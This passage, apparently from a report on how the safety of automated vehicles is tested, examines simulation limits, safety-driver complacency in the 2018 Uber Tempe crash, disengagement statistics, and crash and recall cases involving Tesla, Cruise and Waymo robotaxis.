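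Running each test in several simulators, as two projects mentioned in the survey do, may not make up for the shortage of physical tests, because the simulators may share mistakes. Having separate teams write several versions of a flight control program has the same weakness. If none of the simulators models spray from a wet road, for example, none of the tests will show that spray can block the car's view.

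Safety assessors already accept some simulated evidence. According to the survey, guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which sets vehicle regulations, recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any claim that goes beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, also requires physical checks of its virtual tests, but its procedure allows the simulated car to have idealised perception. In the 2025 experiment, the lidar system's failures disappeared when it had perfect knowledge of the obstacles. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore warn that passing such a procedure does not establish that a car's perception is robust.

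### The test nobody planned

Even if the simulator had reproduced all 23 GoMentum track runs to the centimetre, the scenario would still have contained only one pedestrian, who walked in a straight line at one metre a second and stopped once. The search would not have added a second pedestrian walking in the opposite direction.

Physical tests are somewhat more likely than simulations to include conditions that nobody planned for. Nobody at GoMentum had asked what Apollo would do on a slight slope, but the track had one, and it may have changed how the car turned. A real background, low sun or a dirty lens can also affect a test unexpectedly. But the operators of a closed track keep out strangers, stray dogs and other traffic for safety, which also removes most of the situations that the engineers might have failed to foresee.

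## Supervised testing on public roads

Engineers test on public roads mainly to expose the software to unplanned situations that a closed track excludes. These situations can also injure people who aren't part of the test. Companies try to limit this danger by giving the software control in stages, with a person ready to step in during most of them.

### From shadow mode to an empty car

In shadow mode, a person drives while the automated driving system uses live sensor data to choose a path and speed. The system logs its commands instead of sending them to the steering and brakes. Engineers then look for moments when its plan differed from what the driver did. Suppose such a car passes the woman in the yellow raincoat. The driver slows down, but the system mistakes her for a road sign and plans to continue at 40 kilometres an hour. From the log, the engineers find a potentially fatal fault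 without having exposed her to more risk than any other car would.

Shadow mode, like replaying a recorded drive, cannot show how other road users would have reacted to the system's choices or whether its small errors would have built up. Engineers also need a rule for which disagreements between the system and the driver to examine, because two careful drivers rarely choose exactly the same speed and the human is sometimes wrong.

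In the next stage, the system drives while a safety driver watches. Errors can now build up, and other road users react to what the car does. But takeovers by the safety driver hide some failures, because nobody knows for certain what the car would have done, so engineers have to estimate it in simulation. The safety of everyone near the car depends on both the software and the safety driver's attention.

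The company may then keep an employee aboard who no longer acts as a driver but can stop the car or call for help. This stage can show the company whether passengers get in and out safely and whether its remote staff can free a stuck car. Any passengers now share the risk. In the last stage, the car runs with no employee aboard. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, carried safety monitors at first, and in December 2025 the company put a few into service without them, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Robotaxis Involved in 14 Crashes in Eight Months*.

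Crash reports show how far the industry has moved through these stages. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, Espeland (2026) analysed 1,437 crashes of cars and other light vehicles for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The share of crashes involving a vehicle with no safety driver rose from 5 per cent in 2021 to 89 per cent in the first half of 2025. Espeland links the growing number of driverless crashes to higher driverless mileage, so the figures don't show that removing the driver made the cars less safe.

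### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, who was 49, was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The details come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but sets no rules, reconstructed the crash from the car's records.

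The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's system, and it had been driving itself for 19 minutes on an 11-mile test loop. The road was dry and the street lights were on. As the car approached in the right-hand lane at about 45 miles per hour (72 kilometres per hour), Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
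|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along that lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

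The sensors detected her in time, at about 350 feet (107 metres), and the system tracked her until the crash, but it failed to identify her or predict her path. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. At 1.5 seconds before the crash, it planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later she had walked too far for that plan to work.

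The designers had assumed that people cross roads at crosswalks, so the software could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing only there. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's measured movement if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, but it never gave Herzberg that label. After the crash, Uber added crossing between junctions as a possible goal. It also made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, so that a wrong label would do less harm.

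Uber knew that its cars would meet jaywalkers and left the hazard to the safety drivers. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for it, and the drivers told the NTSB that they met jaywalkers routinely. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. In the preceding 18 months, they had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car, usually from behind. None of this experience had led the company to change the assumption.

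The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake. Because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, it had programmed the software to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. The delay was meant to give the software time to check whether the danger was real, or the safety driver time to act. No sound alerted the driver when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it. The software was then allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The impact came 0.2 seconds later, at 39 miles per hour.

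The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the automated system was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it might have been too favourable. But Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, repeated the situation on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

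### Watching a system that rarely fails

Uber required the safety driver to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. But she had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show for the whole trip. A camera facing her showed that she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. One glance, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 miles per hour to travel more than 500 metres. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

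The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. It named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system closely because it nearly always works. The driver had completed at least three weeks of training, driven the loop 73 times in automated mode and received a performance award.

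Researchers have found complacency in simulated industrial control rooms, air traffic control and aircraft crashes. The NTSB cites their finding that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. A safety driver may therefore become less reliable as the software improves.

Ordinary drivers also looked away from the road more and did other things once automation was on, according to several studies reviewed in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021). They were less distracted when traffic or visibility got worse. When researchers told drivers to watch the traffic, or gave them a reason to, the drivers were more aware of their surroundings than when driving manually, because they did not have to steer. This suggests that people can supervise well if something keeps them motivated, which is hard to arrange for a whole shift on a familiar loop.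 People also vary greatly in how well they can keep paying attention, according to *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026).

Takeover time is how long a driver takes to assume control after being asked to. On the Tempe trip, 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and the safety driver took control three seconds later. She had 0.2 seconds of warning before the crash. Responding quickly to an alert doesn't help much when the software has not recognised the danger, which is when a test car most needs a safety driver.

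A camera that detects inattention can help, but mostly before an emergency. If one had chimed whenever the driver looked away for three seconds, the chime during her last glance would have sounded three seconds before the impact. By the NTSB's figures, she had to brake about two seconds before the impact to stop in time, so she would have had about one second to look up, understand and react. An alert would have had much more effect 23 minutes earlier, during her 26.5-second glance, if a supervisor had received it and ended the trip.

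Uber already had a camera in the car, but supervisors rarely looked at its recordings. When they did check, usually after someone had reported a colleague, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. In autumn 2017 it also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The second person's official job had been to record events, but the NTSB points out that this person could also have noticed a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

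Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees, but none worked solely on the safety of road tests. The division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations served as safety manager without experience in safety management. It tested employees for drugs only sporadically, despite its own policy, and had no programme for managing fatigue. The NTSB found no sign that drugs or fatigue had affected the safety driver, but it saw these gaps as evidence of an inadequate safety culture, which had also allowed her distraction to go unnoticed.

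The standards body SAE International had already published the first edition of J3018, its guidelines for road-testing prototypes, in 2015. It covers the training and oversight of test drivers, the choice of routes, gradual progress to harder ones, and when and how the driver or the system should end automated driving. But it sets no performance criteria, so a company could follow it without measuring how many failures its drivers notice. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) proposes a stricter principle, that the safety case for road testing (the structured argument that the tests are safe enough) should consider how well supervisors perform in practice against the kinds of failure that the engineers expect. A driver who reliably corrects a slow drift out of the lane may still miss a sudden failure that happens once a month.

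The problem persists in cars that customers drive. The NTSB (2026) investigated crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia in which partial automation was in use. Two people died in the Philadelphia crash. According to the records, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered just before either crash. Drunk driving and the limits of the systems meant to check drivers' attention were also issues in these investigations.

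### Counting disengagements

California requires companies that test with safety drivers to report every year how often their systems disengage. Because disengagements are far more common than serious crashes, trends in them appear much sooner. Zhao and colleagues cite one analysis in which disengagements per mile fell as companies accumulated mileage over three years, but argue that this trend cannot support a safety claim.

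One reason is that a simple count gives every disengagement the same weight. The Tempe trip had two. In the first, the system announced that it was handing over, and the driver took control for ten seconds before switching it back on. The second occurred when she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The count also depends on the safety driver. A nervous driver takes over when the car would have handled the situation, or when the ride is only uncomfortable. An inattentive driver misses a dangerous moment, and if the car happens not to crash, nothing is recorded. A takeover also does not always prevent a crash. In Espeland's data, the safety driver had deliberately disengaged the system shortly before 28 per cent of the 65 crashes in 2021.

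Zhao and colleagues are mainly concerned that the software and its supervisor change together. In a hypothetical example, the second version of a system fails a tenth as often as the first, but the safety driver has grown used to seeing nothing go wrong.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between failures that need a takeover | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures that the safety driver misses | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
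| Miles between missed failures | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

The company would report a tenfold improvement in disengagements, and its software would be better, but its test cars would have become twice as dangerous to the people around them. Readers could not separate these two effects using the published figure alone.

Public reporting can also create a bad incentive. The NTSB cites a warning by Koopman and Osyk that a company could reduce its disengagements by letting the system keep driving in situations where it would previously have handed over control. A more cautious company, whose system hands over control at the first sign of trouble, would look worse.

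Disengagement records can still help a company plan its testing. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports and found that the models forecast future disengagements well. Engineers can also study individual takeovers as near misses and repair the faults behind them. Zhao and colleagues allow that a forecast could serve as the starting belief in their conservative Bayesian method. But someone would first have to remove the needless takeovers from the logs, add the dangerous moments that nobody noticed, and show that forecasts made with 99 per cent confidence are right about 99 per cent of the time. Even then, an update could make the software worse than the trend predicts.

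### Tesla's Cybercab test fleet

In September 2026, Tesla began letting the public book rides in the Cybercab, a vehicle designed to operate without a driver. NHTSA then opened an investigation into Tesla's self-certification, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Tesla also tests Cybercabs with steering wheels and human drivers, including in cities where it has no driverless permit.

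NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles and of cars with advanced driver assistance. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* lists four reports from the supervised test fleet, all from September 2026 and all with Tesla's system active. The other four concern the robotaxi service in Austin.

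| Place | Speed before the crash | Other vehicle | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, highway | 53 mph | Car | Unknown |
| Austin, highway | 5 mph | SUV | Minor injury, taken to hospital |
| Lehi, Utah, intersection | 11 mph | SUV | Minor injury, no hospital |
| Tampa, highway | Stationary | Car | Damage only |

Playtech's *Opt incidente cu Tesla Cybercab apar în datele americane* gives the same places and speeds, and credits the news site Electrek with finding the reports in NHTSA's data.

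Tesla withheld the written narratives of all four crashes as confidential business information. The car in Tampa was stationary, so the other car probably ran into it. For the other three, the public cannot tell who hit whom or whether the test driver tried to take over. The public also cannot tell from the published details whether the injured people were in the Cybercab or the other vehicle.

These reports also omit the test fleet's mileage, so no one can calculate its crash rate from them. Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, but that figure excludes Cybercabs with steering wheels and all miles with a safety monitor aboard. Tesla files the test-fleet crashes under driver assistance, so they are in a different NHTSA dataset from its robotaxi crashes.

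An earlier release shows that a narrative can change the apparent cause of a crash. In May 2026, Electrek published Tesla's accounts of 17 robotaxi crashes in Austin, most of which the company had previously kept confidential. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one from July 2025, in which the safety monitor asked for help and a remote operator took over, sped up and drove the car over the kerb into a metal fence. The basic entry for that crash gives a collision with a fence at 8 miles per hour, which makes it look like a software failure. In January 2026, another remote operator was driving a robotaxi when it hit a barricade at a construction site.

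According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), NHTSA's order is the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. NHTSA has proposed extending it for three years. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports the extension and calls mandatory reporting essential to oversight.

### Bystanders who never agreed to the test

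Unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, Herzberg had not consented to the test, and a company cannot get consent from everyone its cars will pass. Supporters of road testing can reply that nobody consents individually to other traffic risks either, such as learner drivers, and that automated cars might prevent deaths. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB said that 36,560 people were killed on American roads in 2018 and linked the large majority of these deaths to human error. If automated cars could prevent even a tenth of them, about 300 more people would die for each month of delay.

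This argument assumes that the cars will be safer than human drivers, which the tests are supposed to establish, and that stricter rules for testing would delay them. The Tempe crash suggests that lax testing can also cause delay. After it, Uber stopped all its road tests for nine months and resumed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. By then it had put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that alerted supervisors, and found a way to keep Volvo's emergency braking on. These precautions took money and some engineering time, but they would hardly have delayed the technology by years.

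The comparison with learner drivers also has a weak point, because learners drive under rules that the state sets and enforces, while Arizona required almost nothing of a company that tested with someone in the car. The NTSB recommended that the state require permits rather than ban testing. Companies would apply with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and experts would review the application before the state granted a permit. The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments and that it evaluate them. The assessments were voluntary at the time, and by 2019 only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 held permits to test in California.

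Independent review seems to find things that companies leave out. Pennsylvania did not require a permit, but all six companies testing there had applied for one, and the state asked each for more information before approving its application. The case against detailed rules is that nobody yet knows which ones work. The NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether state rules made testing safer, and California's disengagement reports show how a well-meant requirement can reward the wrong behaviour. That is a reason to choose the rules carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to the company alone, because the company gains from faster testing while bystanders bear much of the risk.

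The legal consequences in Tempe did little to correct that imbalance. A county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

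## Case reports from driverless service

Without a safety driver, nobody in the car can correct its mistakes. The public learns about these mistakes mainly from investigations, news reports and recalls. An American company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to file a recall report with NHTSA, describing the defect and the remedy. Robotaxi companies generally own their cars, so they carry out a recall by updating the software or tightening the limits on where the cars may drive, and they have sometimes finished doing this before filing the report.

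### An unforeseen sequence

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, programmed its driverless taxis in San Francisco to act by themselves after a collision. The software estimated what the car had hit, on which side and how severely. In many cases the car would then pull over out of traffic, and in others stay where it was, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023).

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at nearly 22 miles per hour without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car, which struck her 0.8 seconds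 later and ran over her with a front wheel. The Cruise car stopped, then set off again a twentieth of a second later to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise (2024) commissioned and published an investigation that includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, which traced the second movement to two errors. The woman was so low and so close that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore registered a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to one by pulling over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have ended the manoeuvre at once, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. If either the position or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still. It finally stopped because its wheels were slipping against her body and the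 software treated this as a mechanical problem.

The failure was a functional insufficiency of the kind that ISO 21448 covers, and the triggering condition was a person lying in front of the car after another car had hit them. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the usual sense.

Exponent also concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a human driver probably could not have. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) disputes the first point using figures from Exponent's analysis. When she entered the car's lane, the car was 21.5 feet away and moving at 18.4 miles per hour. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at about 5 metres per second squared from that instant, or at about 7 if the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond. Both rates are possible on a dry road. The software sent its first braking command about half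 a second after she entered the lane, too late to stop before reaching her.

Koopman's stronger argument concerns the few seconds before that. The car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for how a collision between two other road users might affect the car's lane. The car would have had more time if it had slowed down at either point.

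Cruise's staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. The sequence was unanticipated, although a jaywalker, an inattentive driver and a car in the next lane are each ordinary. Koopman accepts that designers cannot foresee every such sequence, but argues that they could have required the car to establish where everyone was before it moved again. The car could also have waited for Cruise's remote staff, who connected within five seconds, when it was already dragging the pedestrian. Koopman suggests that the designers may have been reacting to public anger about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic.

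Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the collision software so that a car in the same situation would stay put. The company estimated that without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of such a collision in five million miles is between 5 and 39 per cent, so even a careful programme of road tests on that scale would probably have missed the problem.

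More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the first meetings with regulators on 3 October 2023. In most of those meetings, Cruise's staff played a video of the dragging but did not mention it, and the internet connection may have failed during that part of the video. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left the dragging out. The law firm that Cruise hired blamed these failures on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company has since closed.

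### Many cars in trouble at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. At some of them, a car sent a request to Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service. During the outage, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and cars stood still while they waited for an answer.

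A queue like this can form suddenly. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute. If 90 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 110 arrive, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are standing still and the next one will wait three minutes. Each stopped car also holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other Waymos.

Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some blocked emergency vehicles, and the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take the cars off the road immediately. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. Tow truck operators spent hours removing cars.

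Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the power cut was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. The cars crossed many dark signals, which supports her view, since the system could evidently handle a single one. A test with one car, or a smaller power cut, would have gone well. The failure appeared only when hundreds of cars needed help from the same few people at once, and a statistical argument that treats every mile as independent does not account for such failures.

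Several experts suspected at first that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raised that possibility, but also suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received or that Waymo might have managed the queue of requests poorly. Waymo's later explanation fits poor queue management best, but the company gave no figures for requests or waiting times. Smith and a colleague had earlier foreseen this kind of failure and called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote staff.

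Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also revised its emergency procedures. When the cars send fewer confirmation requests, queues are shorter, but people have less opportunity to catch mistakes.

### A hazard detected and wrongly handled

On 20 April 2026, after severe weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove on instead of stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covers 3,791 vehicles because they may slow down for such water on faster roads without stopping.

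The misread raincoat was a failure of perception, but here the sensors and perception software worked. The error lay in what the car did with the information, so more pictures of flood water in the training data might not have helped. Waymo has not given a cause. One guess is that the software gave too much weight to the risk of being hit from behind if the car stopped on a fast road.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This first remedy reduced the ODD rather than improving how the cars drive. Its effectiveness depends on how well Waymo can predict where flooding will occur. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after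 construction zone incidents*.

The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before a car encountered the conditions that exposed it. The flood in Waymo's published simulations was in a cul-de-sac, where cars drive slowly, but the recalled behaviour occurred on faster roads.

### Missed closures on freeways

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. At the launch, one of its engineering directors pointed out that construction work and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The company therefore knew about the type of hazard that its cars later failed to handle.

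On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Waymo told NHTSA that its software might fail to recognise a construction zone or might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. These are different faults, although they look the same to an observer. With the second, a car may detect the cones and still drive past them, much as the car in San Antonio drove into the water.

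The 13 entries happened on only three days, and such clustering is to be expected from cars that share their software. Human drivers also miss closures, but they do not all have the same weakness in detecting them. When cars share software, a single error can send one after another into an area where people are working.

Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes the planned remedy, an update to make the cars detect construction zones and avoid entering them. Freeway rides resumed in July. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic in San Francisco.

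On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered work zones (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It said the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also called them "largely isolated" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). The DMV noted that they happened after Waymo's corrective action for the May incidents. Too little is public to tell whether the update failed, or whether it worked for the closures seen in spring but not for the one on Route 101.

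### School buses and the test of a repair

More is known about Waymo's attempt to prevent its cars from passing school buses. Texas law requires a driver who meets a stopped school bus with flashing red lights to stop and wait until the signals are off. This gives testers an unusually clear oracle, because the law defines what counts as a failure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new way of predicting what other road users will do |
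| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case of the fault that Waymo later identifies |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the repair, a few cars at a time |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall report for 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a wrong answer from a remote assistant |
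| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the repair worked |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Its cars were designed to stop for school buses, but they also had an older feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The two did not conflict until the August release changed the predictions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path. As with Cruise's pull-over, a feature meant to keep traffic moving had put pedestrians at risk.

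The priority feature had not changed, and a test of the new predictions alone might have shown nothing wrong. Only a test of the whole system with a stopped school bus could have revealed the problem. Waymo has not said whether it ran such a test before the release.

In Austin, the school district counted 19 violations in the first months of the school year. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Schools in Atlanta reported six violations between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Nobody was hurt in either city. If any of the Atlanta violations happened before the August release, they must have had a different cause.

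Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company released the fix ahead of its normal schedule. The new software was meant to make a car stay stopped for the bus rather than move to clear the way. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said he believed the cars now did better than human drivers in this respect, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

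The Austin district disagreed. Waymo had written on 5 November that the updates were in place, but by 20 November the district had recorded five more violations. Some cars were still running the old software until 17 November, so those five violations do not prove that the repair failed. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* mentions a further violation on 1 December, which the old software does not explain. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during the morning and afternoon bus runs, and Waymo refused.

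In early December, the district lent Waymo its car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and worked there for four hours. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, quotes the district's head of transportation, Kris Hafezizadeh, as saying that "another two or three violations" followed. By mid-January, the district's total was 24 violations.

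A session like this can collect useful images of buses, lights and stop arms, but it is too small to verify a repair. Even if each car had met a bus every two minutes, the session would have produced only 240 encounters. By the zero-failure formula, 240 successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about one in 80. The car park also lacked most of the conditions a bus meets on a street, such as several lanes of traffic and other drivers who don't stop.

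NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, which investigators reconstructed from video. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on a wide street. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car went by before an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

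The software had stopped the car correctly, but the agent who was there to prevent mistakes made one. The November repair could not have helped, because it changed how the car weighed one goal against another, not how an agent reads a video image. Hafezizadeh described another pattern, in which some cars passed a bus without stopping at all, whereas the recall report covers cars that slowed or stopped and then moved off too early. Cars therefore seem to pass school buses for at least two reasons, and perhaps more, so a company can remove one cause completely and still see the problem return.

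The NTSB later investigated another violation in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened its query, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency did so because most of the incidents had occurred after the date of the remedy.

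That shows the repair was incomplete, but it may still have reduced violations. The faulty release had been on most of the fleet for about nine weeks when Waymo finished the repair, and another 50 weeks passed before the query. If there had been 18 violations in the first period and 25 in the second, most would have come after the repair, even though the weekly rate would have fallen by three quarters. NHTSA's counts for the two periods would show whether the rate fell, but the news reports do not include them.

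Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Both statements can be true if the later incidents fell mostly between November and March. The lack of citations is also some evidence of improvement. The Austin count rose by five in about six weeks before mid-January. At that pace, the roughly four months of term since March would have brought about 15 more violations in Austin alone. Even if police had cited only one violation in three, the chance of no citations would be below 1 per cent.

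Not every violation leads to a citation, though. The incident of 22 September 2025, which Waymo identifies as the first known case of the fault, did not lead to a citation. If the cars have improved, the cause may be the software, better training for remote staff, or different routes at school times. NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused the incidents that happened after the repair.

### Checking a retrained system

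Retraining a network to fix a fault may also change its behaviour in unrelated situations. Engineers have to infer these changes from tests, because they cannot read the difference between two versions of a network and see what it affects, as they can with a patch to ordinary code such as the leap-day repair.

The tests also cover only a sample of the situations in which the fault might reappear, because no two encounters with a school bus are quite the same. By the zero-failure formula, engineers need about 3,000 varied encounters without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand. They can run that many in simulation, if they trust the simulated buses to be realistic enough.

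It is unclear how far this explains the school-bus case. Waymo has not said whether the August change to its predictions came from retraining, or whether the November repair consisted of retraining, new code or both. There also seems to be no published study of how well repairs to retrained driving systems last. But the August release fits the pattern, because a change in one component altered the behaviour of another that nobody had changed. The new predictions may have been more accurate on average but still wrong about what a stopped school bus would do next.

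On 12 January the car sent a question about whether a vehicle was a school bus with active signals. This also suggests that the car had some difficulty with recognition, which is a separate problem from the conflict of priorities in the recall report. If Waymo tried to solve it by retraining on more pictures of buses, the fix might work for buses and streets like those in the pictures and fail for others. The choice of seven buses from different manufacturers suggests that someone had considered this risk.

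The repair in the recall report also sounds like it could be simpler, a rule that staying stopped takes precedence, which engineers may have written as ordinary code. If so, the patch may have worked as intended, and the later violations had other causes. Ordinary code can also have distant side effects, particularly in a large program, but engineers can trace them by reading the code, whereas in a learned component they have to have thought of the right test.

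### From single cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible, and often to show how it happened. Cruise's staff could regard a car dragging a pedestrian as too far-fetched to plan for until it happened in October 2023. Engineers at any company could then check whether their own cars would move with a person underneath.

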